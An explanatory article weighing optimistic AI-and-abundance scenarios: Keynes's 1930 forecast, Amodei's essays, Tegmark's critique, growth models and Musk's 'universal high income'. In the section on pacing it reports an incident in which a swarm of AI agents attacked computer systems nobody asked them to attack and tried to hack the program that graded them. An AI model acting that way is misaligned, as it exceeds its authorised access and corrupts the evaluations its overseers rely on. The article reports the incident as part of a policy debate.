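# Optimistic scenarios for aligned AI and great wealth: what they assume and where they are disputed

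## What an optimistic AI scenario contains

An optimistic AI scenario describes a future in which advanced artificial intelligence does what people want, the economy becomes far richer, and people in general live better as a result. Company heads, economists, forecasters and philosophers have written such scenarios. Some include only cured diseases and cheap goods, while others extend to a world where nobody needs a job, or where machines govern.

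In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) argues that speculation about advanced AI rests on vague concepts and helps the technology industry to overpromise. Part of this criticism concerns writers' motives, which don't determine whether their arguments are sound. The criticism about vagueness is more useful because definitions can partly answer it.

### The terms

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what some party intends. That party may be the developer, the user or people at large, and a writer needs to specify which, because an AI that serves its developer perfectly can still do great harm to everyone else. Grba objects that writers on alignment tend to treat human interests as universal and free of conflict. The objection is fair when a writer doesn't name the party, but it has less force otherwise, because the conflict between people then becomes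 a separate question about who gets to give the AI its orders.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Grba attributes the many rival definitions of AGI to the lack of an agreed account of intelligence. Defining AGI by the work it can do avoids most of that problem, because an employer doesn't need a theory of intelligence to find out whether a machine can do an accountant's job. Full automation goes further than AGI, with machines able to do every job, including plumbing and nursing, at least as well and as cheaply as people.

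In economics, the labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, land, software and companies, so when one share rises, the other falls.

### Four kinds of text

In a forecast, the writer claims that something will happen, and events can prove the writer wrong.

A conditional sketch is a weaker claim, about what would follow if certain conditions were met. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 about the world "if everything goes right", so pointing out that a lot may go wrong doesn't refute him. A critic would have to show that the good results wouldn't follow even if everything did go right, or that the condition is so demanding that the sketch is no use as a guide.

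A recommendation, such as the 2026 scenario AI 2040, describes a course of action that the writer wants people to take. It can be good advice even if governments will probably ignore it. The tests are whether the plan would work, whether anyone could carry it out, and whether another plan would work better.

In a thought experiment, philosophers assume certain facts to isolate a question of value. For example, they might assume that every practical problem has been solved and ask what people would then live for. The scenario has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely.

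Readers often attack a sketch as though it were a failed forecast. It is probably more common, and more harmful, for them to mistake a sketch for a forecast and believe it. The sentence "AI will cure most diseases" can belong to any of the four kinds, depending on the paragraph before it.

A single text can also mix all four, as the economist John Maynard Keynes did in his short essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He concluded that humanity might by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population". He asked readers to suppose that everyone was already eight times better off, in order to consider what they would do with their freedom. He recommended "mild preparations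 for our destiny", by which he meant practising the arts of life before the leisure arrived.

### Seven assumptions

For the good future to arrive, seven things have to go well, and each comes with a plain question.

1. Capability: can the AI do the work?
2. Alignment: does it do what people want of it?
3. Control: who gives it orders?
4. Growth: does output rise?
5. Distribution: who receives the output?
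6. Stable institutions: do law and government last?
7. A life worth living: are the lives good?

They form a chain, in that each builds on the ones before it and none of them guarantees the next.

An AI that can do all of an engineer's work may still pursue the wrong goal. Grba discusses a version of this worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about programs that optimise a fixed objective set by people. If such a program becomes powerful enough, it may do harm by disregarding whatever the objective left out.

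Even if alignment succeeds and the AI does exactly what its users ask, power will be concentrated if the only users who count are one government or one company's board. A few people or one organisation can then decide for everyone else, and nobody can remove them. Alignment makes this danger worse in one respect, because a perfectly obedient AI workforce will not refuse an order.

Even if control is widely shared, growth may be limited by the tasks that still need human time. In a hypothetical case, AI takes over the tasks that fill 80 per cent of working time, at no cost, while the remaining tasks need as much human time per unit of output as before. Output then rises fivefold and stops, even if all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. If those tasks fill half of working time instead, output only doubles. Clinical trials and building permits may be among the tasks that limit growth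 in this way.

Output can also rise sharply while most people gain nothing. In a country with an income of 100, workers might receive 60 and owners 40. If AI multiplies total income by ten and the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 6, workers still receive 60 in total, while owners receive 940. If the labour share falls to 3 per cent, total pay halves even though the country is ten times richer. This is not inevitable, because workers can own capital too, and a government can tax the owners and pay out the proceeds, for instance as a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Grba doubts that technology companies would share their gains with all of humanity, given how they behave now. That doubt about their goodwill is a reason to check each scenario for a law or property right that would distribute the gains.

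A parliament can repeal a law that guarantees everyone a payment. Even if the law stays, the payment depends on working courts and tax offices, and people who live on it can't defend it by going on strike. Bad institutions can also last, a problem usually called lock-in, in which a decision or arrangement becomes practically impossible to reverse. An optimistic scenario therefore also has to address whether people can still correct their laws and government.

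Finally, people who are rich, secure and well governed may be bored or miserable.

Even if each of the seven links has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 48 per cent chance (0.9 to the seventh power). This calculation is easy to misuse. Success at one link can raise the odds at another, as an aligned AI might well give good advice on tax law. People can also reach a good future without every link, since a modest rise in output that reaches everybody may do more good than an enormous one that doesn't. The chain is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for calculating odds.

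The same seven questions apply to every case in the sections below, including the real precedents. Writers who skip a question have usually assumed an answer to it.

### Keynes's forecast, ninety-six years on

Most AI scenarios are too recent to check against what happened, but Keynes's essay is old enough. He wrote it at the start of the Great Depression, when many people thought the age of rapid progress was over. His argument relied mostly on compound interest. He estimated that if capital grew by 2 per cent a year, the world would have seven and a half times as much equipment in a century, and that technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 per cent a year. His forecast that living standards would be four to eight times as high corresponds to growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent a year per person for a hundred years.

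Keynes was right about income. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011, after inflation, at 5.15 times its 1931 level, although Britain grew more slowly than most other advanced economies. American output per person had reached 7.3 times its 1930 level by 2022, according to Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*, and Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* gives a figure of about six for Switzerland. The forecast held even though it assumed no important wars. The economist Jörg Bibow (2024) points out in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* that the Second World War, which began nine years later, set Britain back but in many ways helped the United States.

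The fifteen-hour week is still far off. The average working week in the European Union was 35.9 hours in 2025, down from 36.9 in 2015, according to Eurostat's *Average work week nearly 36 hours in the EU in 2025* (2026). Even the Netherlands, which had the shortest week, averaged 31.9 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the average for private-sector jobs in the United States at 34.4 hours in October 2026. If the EU average kept falling by one hour per decade, it would take about two centuries to reach fifteen hours.

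Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also means each hour off costs them more in lost pay. Keynes in effect assumed the first effect would be stronger. Crafts lists the usual explanations for why hours fell less than Keynes expected, among them new goods that people wanted to buy, advertising, and the wish to keep up with the neighbours. Keynes anticipated the last of these, separating absolute needs, which people can satisfy, from the desire to feel superior to others, which may have no limit. But he seems to have underestimated how much people would work to satisfy that desire. Bibow adds that leisure has become an industry, so people now also work to pay for what they do in their free time.

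Bibow defends Keynes by denying that he expected a fifteen-hour week to be the general norm by 2030. Keynes's text gives this some support, since he put no date on the fifteen-hour week and warned that avarice would have to remain useful "for at least another hundred years". But this reading makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, and Bibow accepts that people today work significantly more than Keynes thought likely.

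Crafts defends Keynes's forecast by counting hours over a whole life. A 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, and his expected lifetime hours outside sleep and paid work rose by 58 per cent. Crafts calculates that Keynes would have predicted a rise of 53 per cent, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts foresaw in the 1930s. On this measure, the world did better than the forecast. But the total includes housework, which men now do much more of. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, against the 56 or 57 per cent that a Keynesian forecast would have implied. More than two-thirds of the extra time comes in retirement, and Crafts thinks people kept working long hours partly to pay for it.

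Distribution is the least developed part of the essay. Keynes limited his prediction to "progressive countries" and expected ever larger groups of people to escape from need, but he didn't explain how the gains would reach them. Average incomes in the poorest countries are still below $1,000 a year, and those in rich countries are more than 50 times higher, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). Bibow describes a surge in inequality within rich countries since the 1970s, steeper in the United States than in Europe.

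Keynes was gloomier about life without work than his reputation suggests. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" and thought that most of the idle rich of his day had failed disastrously at using their freedom. Retired people are the closest thing we have to a large-scale test, and they seem to be doing well. Crafts cites British surveys from 2011 to 2015 in which average life satisfaction was 7.8 out of 10 at age 65 and 7.7 at 85, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But most retired people have a career behind them and friends in the same position, so it isn't clear how much we can infer from their contentment about a 25-year-old who will never have a job.

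Keynes's success in predicting growth is also weaker support for the AI scenarios than it may seem. He didn't have to ask whether machines would do what people wanted, so his record has no bearing on alignment. He also expected "technological unemployment", the loss of jobs to machines faster than people find new uses for labour, to be temporary. So far he has been right, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put American unemployment at 4.1 per cent in October 2026. But these job losses were temporary because people found new work that machines couldn't do, and under full automation there would be no such work.

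## Amodei's essay: a century of progress in ten years

Keynes reached his forecast by compounding the growth rates of his day over a century. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei asks what would happen if a century of progress took ten years. He writes about the five to ten years after a certain kind of AI arrives, and covers health, mental illness, poverty, government and work in turn. His company, Anthropic, sells AI, so he has a financial interest in an optimistic answer, and he concedes that company heads who praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. But he gives reasons for most of his numbers, so readers can check them.

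### A country of geniuses

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought in 2024 that it could exist as early as 2026. Powerful AI in this sense is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, since each copy outperforms the most capable humans at anything they can do on a computer.

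Amodei rejects two common guesses about how much such a system would speed up progress. He thinks it could not transform the world within days, because even geniuses have to build hardware and wait for cells to grow. He finds it just as implausible that it would have almost no effect, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make faster progress. To find a position between the two, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force with many pilots and few planes gains little from one more pilot. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence, namely how much a bit more of it helps with a given task and what runs short once there is plenty. He calls this extra benefit the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five things that can run short or get in the way.

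- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors multiply, so an enormous gain in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
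- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
- Physical laws set hard limits, for instance on the energy that a computation needs.

Most of these limits become less restrictive with time. An AI might design a bigger particle accelerator, or find a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment. Amodei therefore expects the limits to hold AI back at first and AI to find ways around them later. The dispute is about how long that takes. Nielsen (2024) holds a similar view in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. He points out that science depends on observations, some of which take a long time, and he expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks while new ones appear.

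The newsletter Noahpinion reports a more radical doubt from François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities. He conjectures that intelligence has diminishing returns, and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly perfect. His conjecture, if right, would weaken Amodei's case less than one might expect, because the case depends at least as much on the number and speed of AI copies as on how intelligent each one is.

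### The case for fast biology

Amodei used to work in biology and neuroscience, and he is most confident about health. He starts from the claim that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.

He then argues that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of money or time. The same few researchers tend to make them, often in small projects that nobody thought promising. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams can work at once. He concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would give 50 to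 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries do depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

The evidence about missed opportunities is weaker than it looks, because hindsight makes it easy to see that the bacterial system was worth pursuing. A biologist in 1990 faced thousands of curiosities, most of which led nowhere, and even a genius might have had to test many of them. Still, an AI that could run the tests as well as choose them would have an advantage. Amodei insists that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments, not just a program for analysing data. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

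Turning discoveries into cures is harder. In 2024, Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he supposed that very effective drugs might take about a year. But in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he puts the typical time at seven to eight years in the United States and Europe, and warns that AI will overload the system unless regulators reform it. At that pace, a decade has room for only one round of trial and error, instead of the several possible at one year per drug.

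He therefore wants regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and comparison groups built from existing data instead of newly recruited patients. Such changes would help least with diseases that develop slowly. Researchers can tell within months whether a vaccine prevents infection, but they may have to wait years to learn whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's. Amodei admits that people might double the human lifespan within his ten-year period without yet knowing they had done so.

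A few of his targets also go beyond the trends he cites for them. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and he thinks a compressed century could cut deaths by 95 per cent or more. At 2 per cent a year, the rate would fall by 87 per cent in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95 per cent, so AI would have to beat the trend as well as compress it. He supports his target of a 150-year lifespan by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. As he acknowledges, much of that gain came from fewer children dying, so it is weak evidence that ageing can be slowed.

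### Less sure outside the laboratory

Amodei is less confident about areas outside biology. He hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, because campaigns have wiped out diseases before and some cures are easy to distribute. He is less sure that AI can make poor countries rich, because economies are complicated, officials may be corrupt, and governments may not want advice from AI. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace and democracy by default, since it can help dictators with propaganda and surveillance as well as help dissidents.

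He finds the economics of work harder still. For a while, he expects people to keep jobs through comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to trade with someone who is worse at everything, so long as they are less bad at some things than at others. In the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this stops working. He mentions a universal basic income as probably a small part of the answer, and an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, but says that nobody has yet done a good job of imagining what should come next. (He worries less about whether people could find meaning without jobs.)

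So Amodei argues at length for only some of the seven assumptions. He openly assumes capability and alignment. An aligned AI, in his account, wouldn't break laws or harm people to get results, and he treats unaligned AI as a subject for a different essay. He leaves open how the wealth would be distributed. This approach is reasonable for a conditional sketch, but the essay doesn't explain how the money would reach a worried office worker.

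### Twenty per cent a year

Amodei's boldest figure is for developing countries, whose economies grow by 20 per cent a year in what he calls a dream scenario. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. His precedent is the group of East Asian economies that sustained growth of about 10 per cent in the late twentieth century. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa was about $2,000 a year when he wrote, against $75,000 in the United States. He says that 20 per cent growth would raise it to China's level at that time in five to ten years.

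At that rate $2,000 becomes about $12,400 after ten years, close to China's figure of roughly $13,000. After five years it is only about $5,000, so the claim holds only at the end of Amodei's range. This calculation also assumes that income per person grows by 20 per cent a year, whereas Amodei writes about GDP, the output of the whole economy. If the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, income per person reaches about $9,700 in ten years and takes almost twelve to match China's. The larger problem is that the East Asian precedent supports only half that growth rate, which would turn $2,000 into about $5,200 in a decade.

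In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei recalls having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible, and he no longer limits the figure to poor countries. This is a much stronger claim, because a poor country can grow quickly by copying what rich countries already have, while a rich country growing at that speed would need a great many new inventions, or machines that replace workers on a very large scale.

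### The slowest task

Economists who doubt such growth rates usually point to weak links. When tasks complement each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, the slowest task limits total output. Suppose half of all tasks become *s* times faster, the other half don't change, and no workers switch tasks. One simple way to combine the tasks is the harmonic mean, an average that the slowest items dominate, which gives output of 1 ÷ (0.5/*s* + 0.5) times its old level. Output rises by 82 per cent if *s* is 10 and doubles if *s* is infinite, at which point further improvement in AI at those tasks adds nothing.

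If all the workers from the automated half move to the remaining tasks, output rises more, quadrupling under the same formula. Growth of 20 per cent a year for ten years multiplies output by about 6.2. To reach that in this model, AI would have to make about 84 per cent of tasks free and instant if workers stay put, or about 60 per cent if they all move. So weak links don't rule out explosive growth, but that growth depends mainly on how many tasks AI can take over and very little on how well it does them. This is close to Amodei's own point about limiting factors.

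Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) build this kind of dependence into their model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily one task can stand in for another, at 0.5, which makes total output a harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. Much of the argument depends on this number, but they report that published estimates run from below one to above one. With an elasticity above one, tasks replace each other so readily that unlimited output of half of them would make total output unlimited too.

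Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2026 paper, developed a well-known family of growth models in which extra research raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. The 2026 model follows that tradition. AI speeds up research, but physical tasks still hold it back, and by 2030 faster research adds well under 1 per cent to output per worker even in the most extreme scenario. Other models, including one that Jones co-wrote in 2019, allow runaway growth. The 2026 paper leaves out rapid progress in robots and some of the feedback between research and automation that could cause runaway growth, and it describes its estimate of the research effect as a probable lower bound. Its cautious forecast is therefore much better supported for the next few years than for the 2030s.

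The paper describes three scenarios for the United States and attaches no probabilities to them.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Where similar figures appear |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 per cent higher | slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu |
| Substantial | 8.3 per cent higher | bank and consultancy forecasts from 2023 |
| Extreme | 32 per cent higher | studies of growth after AGI |

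Multiplying a few modest fractions produces a small estimate like Acemoglu's. If AI can help with 20 per cent of tasks, firms use it for a quarter of those, and it cuts the cost of each by 30 per cent, the economy saves 1.5 per cent. Anyone who expects far more has to say which of the three numbers will rise, and by when.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs, such as construction, is 34 per cent higher. Output is almost a third higher than it would have been without AI, but total pay is no higher because the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If output without AI is set at 100, workers receive about 59 out of 132 instead of 60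 out of 100.

Anthropic's in-house institute published the paper, which is a reason for some care, though a company that wanted to advertise would be unlikely to lead with mass unemployment. When the researchers put the same questions to 10,980 American adults, the median answers were close to the substantial scenario, which is much less than Amodei expects and a good deal more than Acemoglu expects.

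### What two years can show

Amodei's ten-year period begins only when powerful AI arrives, and in June 2026 he still thought that was a year or two away. Most of the essay therefore can't be judged as of December 2026, but the part about capability can already be tested.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved theorems, and results in mathematics have so far supported this prediction. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder from December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematics is also the field least affected by the limiting factors Amodei describes, since proving a theorem doesn't require cells, patients or permits.

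One disputed case comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, though he didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations. Even if Claude made the discovery independently, nobody knew in early October what the system does, and working that out for the original CRISPR took longer than noticing it.

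AI-designed drugs can't yet provide much evidence for or against the essay's prediction. Companies are testing them in people, but a candidate that entered the regulatory pipeline when the essay appeared would leave it in late 2031 or 2032 if it took the usual seven to eight years.

The American economy looks healthy and fairly ordinary. The government's revised estimate of 25 November 2026 put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). The upward revision came partly from companies' spending on AI. Output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures are weak evidence for the sceptics, because in the model of Korinek and colleagues nearly all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027.

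### The entente of democracies

Amodei doesn't expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he proposes a strategy to make it do so. He calls it the "entente", a term from a paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build more powerful systems quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. At the same time, it would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its aims, until even its rivals preferred joining to competing. At best, he thinks, this could bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

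The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if democracies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" that both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI, because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

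Stated this way, the disagreement is more about alignment than China. Amodei's coalition gains something real by winning only if the winner can control its AI; otherwise, it makes no difference which country wins. In January 2026 Amodei denied that misalignment was inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but called it a real risk. One reader of Tegmark's essay added that people also disagree about whether losing control of AI or living under a permanent dictatorship is more likely, and about which would be worse. That seems right, and it explains why people who fear AI can give opposite advice about racing.

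Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as it does for aircraft and medicines, and would forbid AGI until its makers could give numerical guarantees of safety. He believes tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI. Amodei's argument about biology implies that they can't, since his tenfold speed-up comes from an AI that does the whole job of a scientist. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, is a tool in Tegmark's sense, but its success in one narrow area doesn't show that tools could do the same elsewhere. Tegmark's plan also needs China's leaders to share his estimate of the danger, because otherwise they would have no selfish reason to hold back.

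Neither proposal fully addresses who would command the AI. Nielsen worries about a dictator or a doomsday cult controlling an obedient AI, but the same worry applies to a democratic coalition with overwhelming military force. Amodei says little about this risk in the 2024 essay. By January 2026, he wanted firm limits on what democracies do at home, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda. He feared that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, and he thought AI companies needed watching too.

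### From racing to pacing

Amodei's later essays keep the hopes he expressed in 2024 but change the plan for reaching them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he repeats his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He also warns that concentrated wealth alone could endanger democracy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today, and Amodei notes that Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. He worries about what happens when the economy no longer needs ordinary people's work, because that need gives them some influence over their governments.

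Amodei still considered any attempt to stop AI, or even to slow it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down. At most, he thought democracies could slow down slightly by denying China chips and using the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Anthropic similarly argued in May that democracies must lead in AI and not waste their advantage in computing power.

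In June Amodei asked for binding rules. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. For workers he proposed insurance against falling wages and, if job losses prove large and lasting, long-term income support from taxes on AI companies or capital gains. This begins to answer the question he left open in 2024, although the hard part is getting a legislature to pass it. He also restated the plan for a coalition, with more detail on sharing chips among members and withholding them from others.

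Then in September he changed his mind about speed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet.

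Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators working inside them the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for work on alignment and stresses that he doesn't want to halt progress.

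Others in the AI industry took similar positions. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing down.

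Tegmark had asked for restraint two years earlier, and Amodei has moved some way towards him. But Amodei hasn't given up the entente, and critics think it conflicts with restraint. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger, and that such language may also turn the Western public against cooperating. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It remains unclear how large a lead would be dangerous, in which abilities, and how it would become military domination when factories and energy also count.

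The complaint about evidence is the better of the two. Rivals have signed arms treaties despite using harsher language about each other. Withholding chips may give China a reason to bargain, but it may equally convince Chinese leaders that any agreement is a trick to keep them behind. In December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted such an agreement would hold and preferred measures such as national regulation and chip controls.

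Amodei's timetable for medicine has not changed. In 2024 he imagined the major cures arriving in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive schedule, and in September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Both predictions give a range of 2031 to 2036. If the slowdown he now asks for delays powerful AI by a year or two, the cures should presumably come that much later too.

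## Musk's universal high income: goods so cheap that everyone is rich

Amodei's essay leaves open who would receive the new wealth. Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, says AI and robots will make so much, so cheaply, that everyone will enjoy a "universal high income". Unlike Amodei, who wrote a conditional sketch, Musk mostly makes forecasts, often with dates, and he stands to gain if people believe him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status*, reports that Musk wants the humanoid robot Optimus to provide 80 per cent of Tesla's value, and that SpaceX's stock market launch in June 2026 took his fortune past $1.1 trillion.

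### What Musk has said since 2023

Musk was already using the phrase "universal high income" in November 2023, in a conversation with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, after a summit on AI safety. He expected a point to come "where no job is needed" and people work only for their own satisfaction. He said the high income would be "somewhat of a leveller" (The National, 2023). Taylor (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* that Musk also thought AI might wipe out humanity.

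Musk later added dates to his forecast. In November 2025 he predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, like growing your own vegetables when the shop sells them (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*). A month later he posted that there would be no poverty in the future "and so no need to save money" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 he told The Economist that money wouldn't matter by 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The remark about saving is bad advice even if his forecast is probably right, because being poor in old age, which may happen to someone who doesn't save if Musk is wrong by a decade, is much worse than missing a few holidays to save for a retirement that turns out to be free.

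Musk came closest to proposing a policy in April 2026, when he called "checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He said the checks wouldn't cause inflation because output would grow far more than the money supply (Fox Business, *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*).

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch for technology executives, Musk spoke to reporters at the White House beside President Trump. Kanchwala, in *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*, quotes him calling an age of abundance "by far the most likely outcome". He promised everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present was getting. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs had always changed, and recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand (Stanciuc, 2026,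 *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). Citing Trump, he said unemployment hadn't risen and demand for workers was strong.

It is unclear whether Musk expects demand for human labour to end. In 2023 he predicted a world without necessary jobs, in April 2026 he predicted unemployment that would call for federal cheques, and in September he predicted that jobs would change. Hilotin, in *Elon Musk*, takes the White House remarks to mean that demand could stay strong during the transition. This reading makes the statements consistent, but it undermines the comparison with the bank clerks, who could find other work, which nobody could do under full automation.

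Musk's remarks about money also conflict, because he predicts both cheques and a future in which money doesn't matter. Perhaps the cheques, too, are for the transition. But in a January 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that the future currency would "essentially just be wattage". Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* reports that he had conceded in November that power, electricity and mass would remain constraints. If electricity is scarce enough to serve as a currency, anything that takes electricity to make still has a price. Musk also predicted both universal high income and social unrest when the January interviewer asked how to get the first instead of the second.

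### From robots to free goods

Musk gives few details, but the argument behind his forecasts seems to have four steps.

1. AI and robots learn to do all work, including building more robots.
2. The robots multiply until labour costs practically nothing.
3. Without wages to pay, companies can make goods for almost nothing, and competition forces them to charge almost nothing.
4. Sharing things that cost almost nothing is easy, so everyone gets plenty.

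The first step is plausible in the long run, but the dates are doubtful. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that full automation is coming but told Rogelberg she expects it to take longer, because robots are expensive and specialised, and engineers have been improving machines for two centuries, so further progress gets harder. Optimus has had repeated production delays. AI software, by contrast, has become much cheaper. Companies paid $2.50 per million tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model processes) in April 2025, down from $10 a year earlier.

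If each robot could build one more every year, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. But the copies need motors, chips, copper and electricity, so the number of robots can grow only as fast as the slowest of these supplies allows, which is the weak-link problem again. Musk expects the economy to be more than ten times its present size in ten years, according to StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*. That would require growth of 26 per cent a year, compared with 15 per cent in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

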